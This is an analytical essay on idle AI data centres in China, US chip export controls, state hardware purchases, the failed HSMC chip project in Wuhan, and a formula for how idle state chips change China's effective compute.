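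Many newcomers had much less skill. Data Center Knowledge's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (2024) summarised Chinese press investigations that found data centre companies lacked the ability to run complex AI work and had overestimated demand. According to Guancha, 1,000 poorly connected and crudely scheduled chips can do less work than 200 well-tuned ones. Wallstreetcn's *The Hidden World of China's Computing Power* (2025) reported that many cards were still in their boxes.

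Location also put customers off. Helen Fang, head of industrial research at HSBC, told Che that the idle government-backed centres tended to be far from the biggest cities or too small for mainstream demand. The national programme to move computing west aimed to keep network delays to 20 milliseconds or less by 2025, but a project manager told Reuters that many remote sites still missed that target. CAICT said the main hubs had basically met it for connections between them, but that does not help customers whose nearest centre is outside a hub.

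But a western or northern site can do well. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with cheap power and a short route to Beijing, has attracted several of the big technology firms. Huxiu reports an expansion there from 1.2 gigawatts to 12.5, though only the larger figure includes planned capacity.

Buyers of domestic chips also had to adapt their software, and the chips can perform poorly until a good team does this. In the Alibaba study, one non-Nvidia chip, which the researchers call XPU-A to hide its maker, had better theoretical specifications than the H20 but at first ran generative AI at only 80 per cent of the H20's speed. Alibaba's engineers then improved its performance by up to 43 per cent, and demand from high-priority jobs rose to two and a half times its earlier level. By then, non-Nvidia chips made up about 60 per cent of the cluster. A city-owned company with a few hundred Ascend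 chips is unlikely to have engineers who can do the same.

Demand for computing also paused. Dozens of Chinese companies were training their own large models in 2023, but many had given up by late 2024. TMTPost reported that only about a tenth of 188 officially approved models were still in active training, and that nearly half of the developers had turned to applications. ChinaTalk cautions that these numbers have no stated source. Everyday use of models was growing fast, but from too small a base to make up for the lost training demand. Baidu's models processed 250 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a day in May 2024 and a trillion in August.

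Finally, some owners had little interest in customers. Industry insiders told MIT Technology Review that certain companies had built AI centres to qualify for cheap land or subsidised green power, and that some sold the power back to the grid at a profit. Others had already bought the hardware but switched their centres off because they would have lost more money by running them, as the rent they could get did not cover electricity and maintenance.

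### Shortage and surplus in 2026

The pause did not last. Daily token use across China rose roughly 1,400-fold, from about 100 billion in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026, according to official data that Huxiu cited. However, a token from a small model takes far less computing than one from a large model.

The new demand went mainly to the best hardware. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) reported in July that advanced capacity was scarce while some lower- and mid-tier capacity went unused. Liang blamed incompatible software, poor matching of supply and demand, and inadequate scheduling. Huxiu put use at 90 to 95 per cent on the leading platforms and 20 to 30 per cent at many small centres. Paratera, one of the leading platforms, had orders booked until 2028.

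More domestic production could ease the shortage, but not soon. Huxiu estimated that SMIC could make about 2.6 million AI chips a year, against demand for more than 4.2 million. Chinese technology companies were renting and building computing capacity in South-East Asia, which suggests that the idle chips at home did not suit their work.

The mismatch persisted in late November. "Surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time," Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, told an industry conference that month. In Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, Zheng and other experts described mismatches between chip models, times of day or year, and regions.

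The strongest challenge to the claim that China's data centres are empty comes from SemiAnalysis, the research firm Patel runs. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) counted more than 1,000 facilities building by building, with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts. They call the claim a lazy assumption. ByteDance alone occupies about a fifth of the delivered capacity, and rents nearly all of its share.

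Yet the same study reports high vacancy and heavy price competition among developers. It explains that China's industry grew by renting small spaces to many customers, whereas AI firms want whole buildings. Old capacity can therefore stand empty while companies like ByteDance fill new sites quickly.

A count of buildings also cannot show how busy the chips are. Even at 1.5 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, 4.4 million AI chips would draw less than 7 gigawatts, so most of the 24 gigawatts must power other computers or go unused. A landlord counts a building as let from the day the tenant signs, whether or not the tenant uses it.

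Local governments have kept building. By June 2026 China had more than 500 intelligent computing centres in use, with nearly 400 more planned or under construction. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) described a race among towns and counties that worried some experts. Shatian, a coastal town in Guangdong province, planned to spend 100 billion yuan on a computing park on a barren island by 2030. Jiashan, a county next to Shanghai, had opened the first half of a 5-billion-yuan centre. Jiashan has the advantage of a huge market next door. The Shatian plan is so large for a town that much of it may never be built, in which case it will waste less than the 100-billion-yuan figure suggests.

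SemiAnalysis's account is therefore compatible with the reports of overbuilding. ByteDance's leases are good evidence of demand for large, modern sites, but they aren't evidence that anyone will rent a county's few hundred chips.

### How much computing power China has

An idle share means little without a total. In 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese organisations had access to computing power equal to about 2.8 million H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million:

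| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100 equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented or owned abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

A second ChinaTalk estimate, inferred from how much computing Chinese models require, came to nearly the same total. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both estimates involve a good deal of guesswork, especially about smuggling and foreign data centres. China's share would be roughly an eighth or a seventh of the 20 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to the leading chip designers worldwide.

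Only the first three rows, about 1.8 million H100 equivalents, are inside China, so only that hardware could be wasted in idle local centres. Official figures allow a rough check. CAICT put China's AI capacity in June 2025 at 788 EFLOPS, measured on 16-bit numbers. The official figure for June 2026 was 2,185 EFLOPS, up 177 per cent from a year earlier, which is consistent with CAICT's figure and suggests the same measure. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, so 2,185 EFLOPS equals about 2.2 million H100s, fairly close to ChinaTalk's estimate.

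The official growth rate is harder to believe because it implies that China added 1.4 million H100 equivalents in twelve months, more than all the domestic chips in ChinaTalk's table. Officials have probably become better at counting hardware that already existed.

The idle capacity counted so far looks modest next to these totals. The 274,000 idle chips in CAICT's 2025 figures are about 6 per cent of the 4.4 million in ChinaTalk's supplier counts. The true share could be much higher, since nobody has published figures for the rest, but the 6 per cent also includes the spare capacity that any cloud needs.

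Both totals add up chips' peak arithmetic speed, which overstates how much weak chips contribute. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* notes that Huawei's Ascend 910C reads its memory at 3.2 terabytes a second, against 8 for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so it spends more time waiting for data. Large numbers of weak chips must also exchange more data over the network, which is slower still. If the idle chips are mostly weak and scattered, their share of China's effective compute is smaller than their share of its peak compute.

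### Early capacity and permanent waste

Some of the idle capacity was new. Reuters' review of procurement documents found that state investment in computing centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. Many of the centres its sources described in mid-2025 can't have been open for more than a few months, and even a good data centre takes time to find customers.

Sixth Tone compared the idle data centres to the "dark fibre" of the dot-com boom. American companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed in the late 1990s, and it later carried much of the modern internet. The comparison works for buildings, power lines and cooling, which can sit unused for years and still be useful, but it works poorly for chips. A cable laid in 1999 still worked well ten years later, whereas an AI chip can lose much of its value in two or three.

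A little arithmetic shows the cost of waiting. Suppose the rent a chip can earn falls by a fraction d each year, and the chip is worth running for T years. An owner who leaves it idle for the first year loses this share of its lifetime rent:

d ÷ (1 − (1 − d)^T)

A chip that lasts five years loses 30 per cent of its total rental value if it sits idle for the first year and rents fall by 20 per cent a year, or 43 per cent if they fall by 40 per cent a year. If it sits idle for the first two years, it loses 54 or 69 per cent. So a chip that a city bought in early 2024 and first rented out in 2026 was mostly wasted, even if it has been in constant use since. The loss is smaller if a shortage raises rents, as may happen for the better chips in 2026.

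In late 2024, technical experts at Chinese companies expected the surplus to end by about mid-2025. They were roughly right about the best chips. The national averages rose only slightly, from 32 to 36.8 per cent, which suggests that much of the capacity at the weaker centres was not just built ahead of demand. The clearest permanent losses are cards that nobody installed, centres that closed, and chips that became obsolete before they had customers. No source estimates how many chips fall into these groups.

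Small local centres can succeed. CAICT reports that one in Lichuan, a county-level city in Hubei province, was more than 80 per cent full three months after it began offering two popular Chinese models. A centre in Ningbo has run at over 80 per cent since it opened in 2023. CAICT chose these cases as successes, so they cannot show what is typical, but they show that a small centre can attract customers if it offers finished models and help with using them, since most local companies want to adapt or run a model rather than train one from scratch.

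### Pooling and resale

By late 2024 some local governments were asking cloud companies to rent out their idle chips, and the industry ministry had approved trials of shared computing services in several cities. In 2025 the NDRC began a national review of data centres. It barred local governments from small computing projects and planned to require new data centres to have a signed customer and meet a minimum utilisation rate, according to Malay Mail. Project cancellations had already risen from 11 in 2023 to more than 100 in the eighteen months to July 2025. The restrictions on new projects prevent further waste but don't help cities use the chips they already own.

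Beijing wants a national cloud that would sell spare capacity from many owners, and it wants standard connections between public computing centres by 2028. Chen Yili, an engineer at CAICT, said users would only have to state how much capacity they needed, without worrying about which chips supplied it. Others in the industry doubted this because the centres use such different chips.

The early results in CAICT's 2025 report are small. A platform in Shanghai had listed more than 18 EFLOPS by July 2025, some of it from as far away as Xinjiang, but CAICT does not say how much the platform sold. A platform in Wuxi gathered 3.6 EFLOPS from 20 centres and had served 17 companies, for a total of 24 million yuan. If its chips rented for as much per calculation as H100s did after the price collapse (75,000 yuan a month for a server of eight), that sum would rent the whole platform for about three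 weeks. Weaker chips rent for less, so it may cover a somewhat longer period.

Linking distant centres for training has worked in trials. China Unicom trained a model across sites 300 kilometres apart at over 95 per cent of the efficiency of a single cluster, and China Mobile reported 98 per cent in a similar test. Both companies were connecting well-equipped centres that they controlled. A dozen centres owned by different cities, with different chips and network links, would be much harder to combine.

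Huxiu reported that the national computing network had connected about 70 per cent of China's AI capacity by mid-2026, but that average use was still about 30 per cent. Customers can reach idle chips through the network, but those chips may still not suit their work.

Alibaba's experience suggests that pooling also needs a single owner, one scheduling system and a large supply of work that can wait, such as testing models overnight. High-priority jobs held 68 per cent of the chips in its shared cluster. With all three in place, the company raised the total to 93 per cent by selling the remaining time cheaply for jobs it could interrupt whenever an important one needed the chips. A small centre in a western city usually has none of the three.

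## Would the purchases have happened without the controls?

Chinese state buyers would probably have bought a lot of AI hardware in 2023 and 2024 even if the United States had never restricted chip sales. Generative AI, falling land sales and competition between cities all gave them reasons to build computing capacity. The controls led them to buy more from Huawei and less from Nvidia, and perhaps to buy some hardware sooner, but there is little sign that the controls raised the total.

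### Several causes at once

ChatGPT came out less than eight weeks after the first US rule, so either could have caused a rise in orders during 2023. People in China at the time could not easily separate the two. Sihao Huang, who spent that academic year in Beijing, told 80,000 Hours that policymakers were scrambling to react to ChatGPT, writing AI regulations and changing their semiconductor policies.

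The property slump also roughly coincided with the controls. Local governments' income from selling land-use rights fell from about 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to 6.7 trillion in 2022 and 5.8 trillion in 2023. City leaders who had relied on apartment blocks to raise their investment figures needed something else to build. But the slump also left them with less money, so it explains why they wanted computing centres better than how they could pay for them.

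Chinese local governments had also encouraged overbuilding in other industries before the chip controls. They gave solar manufacturers cheap land and credit until, by about 2012, Chinese factories could make far more panels than the world was installing. Suntech, once the largest panel maker, went bankrupt in 2013. Hundreds of companies later registered to make electric vehicles, many with a city's backing, and most sold few cars or none.

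This habit cannot explain everything, because it was there all along. Something had to direct the cities towards computing in 2023 and not towards batteries or hydrogen. ChatGPT could have done so, and so could the controls or the national plans from before 2022. The explanations do, however, predict different patterns of buying:

| Explanation | Who should increase orders most | What they should buy | When |
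|---|---|---|---|
| US controls | Buyers that relied most on restricted chips | Foreign chips before a deadline, domestic chips after it | Around each US rule |
| The AI boom | Buyers with AI customers, private as well as state | Any good AI chip, in every rich country | From early 2023 |
| The property slump | Cities that depended most on land sales | Whole construction projects, with any chip | As land income falls |
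| Rivalry between cities | Cities whose neighbours have just built | Whatever counts towards a target | After a neighbour's project |

The AI boom is the explanation that best fits the evidence so far. Private orders grew much faster than state telecom operators' orders in 2024, and governments in other countries began buying AI chips around the same time. State investment in Chinese computing centres rose tenfold between 2023 and 2024, but this was more than a year after both the first controls and the release of ChatGPT, so the timing doesn't help show which of them caused the increase.

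### The failed chipmaker in Wuhan

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC) is a case of large-scale local government waste that predates the controls. Boyd's *Billion Dollar Heist* translates an investigation of it by the Chinese outlet 36Kr. In November 2017, Wuhan's Dongxihu district founded HSMC with a company belonging to a man using the false name Cao Shan. The district put up 200 million yuan for a tenth of the shares. Cao's side promised 1.8 billion yuan for the rest and never paid. His business card identified him as a vice-president of TSMC, but he had only a primary-school education.

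In 2019 HSMC hired Chiang Shang-yi, who had led research at TSMC, and used his reputation to buy a lithography machine from the Dutch firm ASML. Builders had to raise the factory ceiling to get the machine in. HSMC held a ceremony for it in December 2019 and mortgaged it, unused, a month later for 580 million yuan. In July 2020 the district government admitted that the project was running out of money. It took over the company that November, and the last employees lost their jobs in early 2021.

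Published accounts of HSMC's losses differ by a factor of eight. Peng, in *Have HSMC's hundreds-of-billions chips been fried?*, wrote that 128 billion yuan had vanished, but that was the planned investment. Gan, in *Out of bargaining chips*, also drawing on 36Kr, reports that city records showed 15.3 billion yuan received by the end of 2019. The lower figure is probably right, because the district's July 2020 report put the shortfall at 112.3 billion of the planned 128 billion, which leaves 15.7 billion. 36Kr calculated that HSMC should still have had 12.4 billion yuan in the bank that summer, but it had little more than 10 million.

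The public share of the loss is less certain. According to Gan, the district put in about 8 billion yuan through two payments in January and March 2019. Boyd reports that money was arriving at 1.5 billion yuan a month by March. At that rate, HSMC would have received over 21 billion by December, far more than the official total, so Gan's account is more plausible. The district therefore lost up to about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) in payments traceable to it, minus whatever it recovered from the site and equipment.

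The district founded HSMC five months before Washington cut off ZTE, the first of the two shocks that turned chips into a security priority. Washington had taken smaller actions earlier, such as a 2015 decision that stopped Intel from supplying processors to several Chinese supercomputing centres, but 36Kr's sources gave a more local motive. A rival district of Wuhan had attracted the memory chipmaker YMTC, and one investor said that local governments see everyone else making chips and think, "why can't we do that as well?" Some contemporary accounts nonetheless blamed the conflict with the United States. Patterson's *China TSMC Rival HSMC Runs Out of Cash, Ex-CEO Says* (2020) called HSMC the latest casualty of the technology war, and Caixin's *Chief Executive Quits Troubled $18.5 Billion Chinese Chip Champ* (2020) placed it in a boom that followed Beijing's push for self-sufficiency amid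 tensions with Washington.

US pressure may still have made the loss bigger. Most of the money seems to have arrived after the ZTE ban, when a district official would have found it harder to refuse a chip factory. But the pressure did not cause HSMC's collapse, since the company obtained its ASML machine and failed because its private owners had neither capital nor competence. Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned memory chipmaker, is a better example of a company harmed by US controls, since it stopped production after Washington cut off its American equipment in October 2018.

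In October 2020 the NDRC told local governments to assess the risks of chip projects better and warned that whoever backed a failed project would be held responsible. Beijing therefore knew about wasteful chip projects two years before the controls. The HSMC case doesn't show how much a city would have spent on servers, because HSMC built a factory and its founders were swindlers. But given that case, critics of the controls cannot assume that there would have been no waste without them.

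### What the controls took away

The controls prevented a lot of purchases as well as encouraging some, so counting only those they encouraged is misleading. Nvidia's revenue from China was $6.16 billion in roughly February to July 2024, up 42.3 per cent on a year earlier, according to figures that ChinaTalk relayed. Nvidia's worldwide revenue rose by about 170 per cent over the same period. If sales to China had grown at the same rate, they would have reached about $11.7 billion.

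The missing $5.5 billion is only a rough estimate of what the controls prevented. Smugglers supplied some of the missing hardware, Chinese firms rented chips abroad, and Chinese demand for training weakened that year for other reasons. But any extra buying that the controls prompted must be weighed against a loss of this size. The critics' argument holds only if the state's political response added more hardware than the ban removed, at least among state buyers.

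### Panic, hoarding and domestic chips

The best-known evidence of panic buying is an account of a technology firm that paid up to twice Nvidia's official prices in 2023 and bought odd lots from small distributors. The account comes from one unnamed planner at what was apparently a private company, so it isn't direct evidence about state buyers.

Panic is also more likely to change when a firm buys chips than how many it buys overall. A firm that buys its 2024 chips in 2023 should buy fewer in 2024. Nvidia's Chinese sales did not dip in early 2024, but sales of the new H20 chip could have hidden a dip.

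The controls also explain only part of the price premium, because AI chips were scarce everywhere in 2023. Comparing prices in China with prices elsewhere on the same date gives a fairer measure. If buyers paid 1.8 times the official price in China and 1.3 times in Singapore, the controls and other local conditions would account for a premium of about 38 per cent (1.8 ÷ 1.3 = 1.38), not 80 per cent.

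By 2026, China's own import restrictions limited the supply of some chips more than the American controls did. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. Washington had licensed the H200 by then, but Beijing was holding back imports. Much of any profit from hoarding H200s in 2025 therefore came from Chinese policy. Those who hoarded A100s and H100s in 2023 profited from American policy, but nobody has counted how many chips they held or how many of the hoarders were state buyers.

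The controls' effect on which chips firms choose is much clearer. Two weeks after the controls were tightened in November 2026, AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reported that all three firms were moving part of their 2027 spending to Chinese suppliers. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips, and was considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware. The release of ChatGPT cannot explain such a sudden change, because it happened four years earlier.

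The same firms did not plan to buy more hardware overall. Three sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow, and one expected Tencent's spending to fall in 2027. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might lower its target of 20 gigawatts of data centres. This evidence covers private companies in the first weeks after a rule, and a telecom operator under political instructions might behave differently.

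Domestic supply also limits what extra state orders can achieve. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an analyst who said that SMIC was running at 98 per cent of capacity and that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, faced a wait of more than a year for the latest chips. If the factories are full, a city that orders a thousand Ascend chips mostly delays another buyer's order. State purchases of domestic chips would then displace many other purchases, whereas in 2024 many private developers had been happy to leave those chips to the state.

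### Beijing's response when Washington loosened the rules

How Chinese officials acted when Washington eased the controls should help show whether the controls had made them want more compute. The first case was Nvidia's H20 chip. Two weeks after the US government said in July 2025 that sales could resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any back doors. In August officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work, and Nvidia told suppliers to pause production. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

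Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, may have made China more likely to turn down the H20 when he said in July that the United States was selling China its fourth-best chip and wanted Chinese developers addicted to American technology. Chinese leaders reportedly found this insulting. But the H20 was also the weakest of Nvidia's data-centre chips on offer, and Chinese chips could handle some of the same tasks, so China gave up less by turning it down than it would by turning down the H200.

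The H200 was a harder test because it was much stronger. Washington was keen to sell it: The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Beijing first blocked the chip at customs and then let in very little:

- By July Washington had approved about ten Chinese buyers, as Quaggin reported, but few chips had shipped. Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission for limited numbers to train models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000.
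- In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Washington had cleared them for up to 100,000 each. Beijing wanted the rest kept outside the mainland to help domestic chipmakers.
- In early November about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for import approval.
- By mid-November Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips and had no current plans to resume, as AsiaOne reported.

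The Hong Kong figure came from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October, which would be about 96,000 chips at $25,000 each, and few had shipped earlier. Nvidia or its distributors may still have owned most of the stock, or the Hong Kong figure may be too high.

An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, and ChinaTalk put all the compute physically inside China at about 1.8 million H100 equivalents. If the estimate of blocked H200s is roughly right, Beijing was keeping out enough chips to increase that total by about a third, at a time when Chinese companies were short of chips. This matters a good deal for the waste claim, because a government whose overriding aim was more compute would have let them in.

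### A lasting signal, a bargaining tactic or an old policy?

One explanation is that the controls left Beijing with a lasting distrust of American supply. After Washington had cut off supply several times, a licence that it could withdraw again was worth little. The strongest evidence is that before October 2022, Beijing already wanted self-reliance but still let companies import Nvidia's AI chips, and Nvidia had 90 per cent or more of the market. Chinese officials gained some justification for their distrust in November 2026, when Washington restricted rented compute less than a year after it had cleared the H200 for export.

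Another possibility is that Beijing was bargaining. The US decision to allow the H200 followed trade negotiations, and a seller may offer something better, such as Blackwell chips or high-bandwidth memory, to a buyer who seems uninterested. Bargaining could explain why approvals came in small batches and why Beijing never announced a formal ban. It explains less well why Beijing kept up the pressure for more than a year while its own companies paid triple for servers. No public concession has followed that would show what Beijing wanted.

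Officials allowed some H200s for training, which Chinese chips do poorly, but wanted companies to use domestic chips for inference, where the gap is smaller. This division suggests the older policy of import substitution, in which governments protecting an infant industry often admit the foreign goods it cannot yet make and keep out the rest. The draft data-centre plan of June 2026 also gave a large share to domestic technology, and officials were working on it half a year after Washington had loosened its rules.

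China's older policy and the lasting lesson of the controls probably worked together to shape its chip purchases. Beijing wanted domestic chips before 2022, but it could not have enforced that preference without crippling its technology firms. The controls gave Huawei guaranteed customers and made a ban on foreign chips easier to defend, and by 2025 Chinese chips were good enough for some jobs. This supports the view that the controls had a lasting effect on which chips China buys, and is evidence against the view that they made Beijing want as many chips as possible.

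However, this test cannot distinguish a cause with permanent effects from something that was never a cause, because removing either one changes nothing. Beijing's cool response to the H200 therefore cannot prove that state buyers would have built as many computing centres without the controls. A comparison with places that never faced the controls is more useful for that question.

### State purchases in other countries

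South Korea is the best comparison, since the United States has never limited its access to AI chips. In 2025 the Korean government set aside 1.46 trillion won (about $1 billion), or about 0.06 per cent of annual national income, to obtain about 13,000 advanced GPUs, which private cloud companies would run. The Chinese local tenders that Caijing counted for 2024 equal about 0.02 per cent of China's national income, or 0.08 per cent if the two telecom operators' computing budgets are included. Caijing's count was incomplete and the years differ, but Chinese state buying does not look far out of proportion to South Korea's.

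India approved a programme of about $1.25 billion in March 2024 and had arranged for more than 38,000 GPUs by late 2025. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a 20-billion-euro fund for AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 chips. India and parts of the European Union would have faced limits under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which was never enforced. But India's programme is older than that rule, and European governments had been buying supercomputers together since 2018.

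In Europe too, governments want their own compute partly because officials worry about depending on American cloud companies. So a government can have strategic reasons to buy compute even if it hasn't lost access to chips. The AI boom and ordinary caution seem to be enough to lead states to buy hardware.

No comparable figures exist for how much of this hardware stands idle in India and Korea, so it is unclear whether their programmes produce waste on a Chinese scale. The programmes also differ from China's in ways that affect waste. India mostly subsidises the rent that users pay for privately owned chips, so a provider earns little from a chip that nobody wants. Korea picked a few experienced cloud companies. Neither country has hundreds of cities whose leaders compete for promotion by opening computing centres, as China does, and that difference predates the controls by decades.

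### A study that could settle it

Researchers could answer this question much better with dated procurement records. *AI-tocracy* (2023) offers a model. In it, the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied whether political unrest led Chinese local governments to buy facial-recognition technology. The economists combined data on nearly 3 million government contracts and more than 9,000 incidents of unrest, and found that local authorities bought more of the technology in the quarter after unrest in their area.

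Places with unrest might differ from quiet places in other ways, so the economists also looked at changes in unrest caused by the weather. These are close to a natural experiment, because rain can keep protesters at home but has no obvious direct effect on a police department's software budget. They also found that the firms that won the contracts went on to write more software.

To isolate the effect of the export controls, a study would need to find buyers who were more exposed to them for reasons unrelated to their demand for computing hardware. The controls applied to all of China on the same day, but some buyers depended more on the restricted products than others. For example, when Washington put the server maker Inspur on the Entity List in March 2023, cities that had always bought from Inspur had a supply problem that cities with other suppliers did not. ChatGPT affected both groups,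 so comparing their purchases could help separate its effect from that of the restrictions.

The researchers would record every order for computing hardware from about 2018, with its date, buyer, chip, quantity and price. They would separate telecom operators, local governments, universities and, where possible, private firms. Orders for ordinary servers, which need no AI chips, would show whether a city was simply spending more on everything. The estimate would be:

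effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

Here A₁ and A₀ are the growth in AI server orders in heavily exposed cities and in other cities, and B₁ and B₀ are the equivalent figures for ordinary servers. Suppose AI orders grew by 80 per cent in exposed cities and 50 per cent elsewhere, while ordinary orders grew by 20 and 10 per cent. The effect would be (80 − 50) − (20 − 10), or 20 percentage points. The researchers should calculate the effect for all AI chips and again for domestic chips alone. If only domestic orders rose more in exposed cities, the controls led buyers to switch brands without buying more chips overall.

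Researchers could then repeat the exercise around later changes in the rules. This would help separate the effect of the controls from that of ChatGPT's release, which happened only once, because Washington tightened the rules in October 2023, April 2025 and November 2026 and loosened them in July 2025 and January 2026. They could use a city's dependence on land sales to help measure the effect of the property slump, and the opening dates of its neighbours' computing centres to help measure the effect of local rivalry. To study waste as well as buying, they would have to match each order with later records of use, which few centres publish.

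Some of the records have the necessary detail. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* describes a university's procurement result from 21 October 2026 that lists two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. Eight cards at that price would cost about 3.5 million yuan, well below the 6 million that sellers were asking for a complete server that month. But only about one in seven of the records that WireScreen examined named a specific chip. Buyers also have good reason to stop naming American chips once selling them becomes illegal, which would make purchases appear to fall even if they hadn't. Researchers could partly correct for this by inferring the chip from its price and required performance.

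Even with perfect records, comparing cities would show only whether those more exposed to the controls reacted more strongly. If the controls convinced officials everywhere that compute was a national priority, orders would rise equally in exposed and unexposed cities, and the estimated effect would be zero. To detect this effect, researchers would need internal Party documents or a comparison with countries like South Korea, which differ from China in many other ways.

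## How much should this effect count in judging the controls?

Extra state buying should count for little in an assessment of the export controls. Even on generous assumptions, it changed China's effective compute by only one or two per cent. That change could have been an increase or a decrease, depending mainly on whether the chips that state buyers left idle would otherwise have gone to someone who needed them.

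### A formula for the change in compute

Suppose the controls lead state buyers to purchase Q extra chips, which they use at a rate Us. China gains Q × Us of effective compute. But other buyers would have obtained some of those chips. If D is displacement, they lose D × Q chips, which they would have used at a rate Um. The net change is therefore

change in effective compute = Q × (Us − D × Um)

Suppose Q is 100,000 chips, Us is 0.2 and Um is 0.6. These round numbers illustrate the formula and are not estimates.

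- If every chip would otherwise have gone to another buyer (D = 1), China loses the equivalent of 40,000 fully used chips.
- If none would have (D = 0), China gains the equivalent of 20,000.
- The loss and the gain balance when D is 1/3, which is Us divided by Um.

Low use alone does not show that China lost compute. A chip used one day in five still adds to the national total if nobody else in China would have had it.

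The balance point depends heavily on the inputs. If state buyers had a utilisation rate of 0.37, roughly CAICT's 2025 average, China would have a net gain until displacement passed about 0.6. Both rates must also measure the same thing, because comparing processor activity in a city's data centre with allocated time at Alibaba would make the city look much worse than it is. Um should be the rate for the buyers who missed out, usually those least willing to pay, because a start-up with a vague plan may use its chips less than ByteDance does.

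Q is the hardest input to estimate, since there is little sign that the controls raised total purchases at all, but an upper limit is easier to find. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives the price of a Huawei Ascend 910B as 120,000 yuan. Caijing counted 27.5 billion yuan in local tenders for 2024. If half of that money went on chips at that price, the buyers ordered about 115,000 chips. Q could reach 100,000 that year from local buyers alone only if the controls caused nearly all of those orders.

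The controls had a clearer effect on which chips state buyers chose. The formula can account for this if it is applied to each kind of chip separately. Suppose state buyers order 50,000 fewer Nvidia chips and 50,000 more Ascends. If Nvidia chips are so scarce that D is 1, private firms buy all 50,000, and China gains the equivalent of 20,000 fully used Nvidia chips. If nobody else wanted the Ascends, using them at 20 per cent adds the equivalent of 10,000 fully used Ascends, which are weaker chips. An instruction to buy Huawei can raise China's effective compute because it moves good chips from owners who would leave them mostly idle to owners who would use them more. This requires Beijing to let private firms buy the Nvidia chips that the state gives up, which it did more readily in 2024 than in 2026.

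### When state orders take chips from other buyers

An extra order for chips pushes up the price or lengthens the queue. Sellers may respond by supplying more, and other buyers by taking fewer. If a 1 per cent price rise brings in s more chips from sellers and leads other buyers to give up d chips, then

D = d ÷ (s + d)

When sellers cannot supply any more, s is zero and D is 1, so every chip the state buys is one that somebody else goes without. When supply responds twice as strongly as other buyers' demand, D is 1/3, the balance point in the illustration. Displacement is therefore high under a cap and low where supply can grow. The limits on supply differed by chip and by year:

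| Chips | What limited the supply | Likely displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20, 2024 | No US cap on the number sold | Low |
| Huawei Ascend, 2024 | Factory output, but many developers avoided the chips | Low |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | Risk and cost, so more arrive when prices rise | Medium |
| Nvidia H200, 2026 | Beijing's import approvals | High |
| Huawei Ascend, 2026 | Full factories and a shortage of memory | High for now |

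Idle state purchases can therefore have opposite effects for foreign and domestic chips. They reduce China's available compute when the chips are Nvidia's, whose supply is capped, but can add a little when the chips are Huawei's Ascends, provided that Huawei can make more chips when it gets more orders.

State purchases mostly can't increase the supply of chips in the short run. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked high-bandwidth memory. A city's order won't relieve that shortage this year. Over five years, guaranteed orders could pay for new factories and memory plants, so the same order might reduce China's effective compute in 2026 and increase it by 2030.

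State orders may also keep existing production going. Blablová and Rahman report that Chinese chips need state support to be viable because SMIC's yields are so low. If some Ascend chips were made only because the state would buy them, its purchases did not take those chips away from private firms.

Displacement also depends on whether a buyer who loses one chip can get another. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said Beijing could guarantee the sale of every domestic chip and also let in Nvidia chips. Under that policy, a firm that lost its Ascends to a city government could buy H20s instead, and the idle Ascends would do China almost no harm. Beijing has instead held back imports of the H200, which makes idle state hardware more harmful.

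Chinese waste can also hurt American companies. McGuire told the journalist Mallaby, in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, that all the American AI companies were extremely short of compute. Nvidia's worldwide output is limited, so an H200 sitting idle in Gansu may be one that a laboratory in California wanted. The argument that Chinese waste is a success for the controls is therefore stronger for Ascends than for Nvidia's best chips.

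### What the formula leaves out

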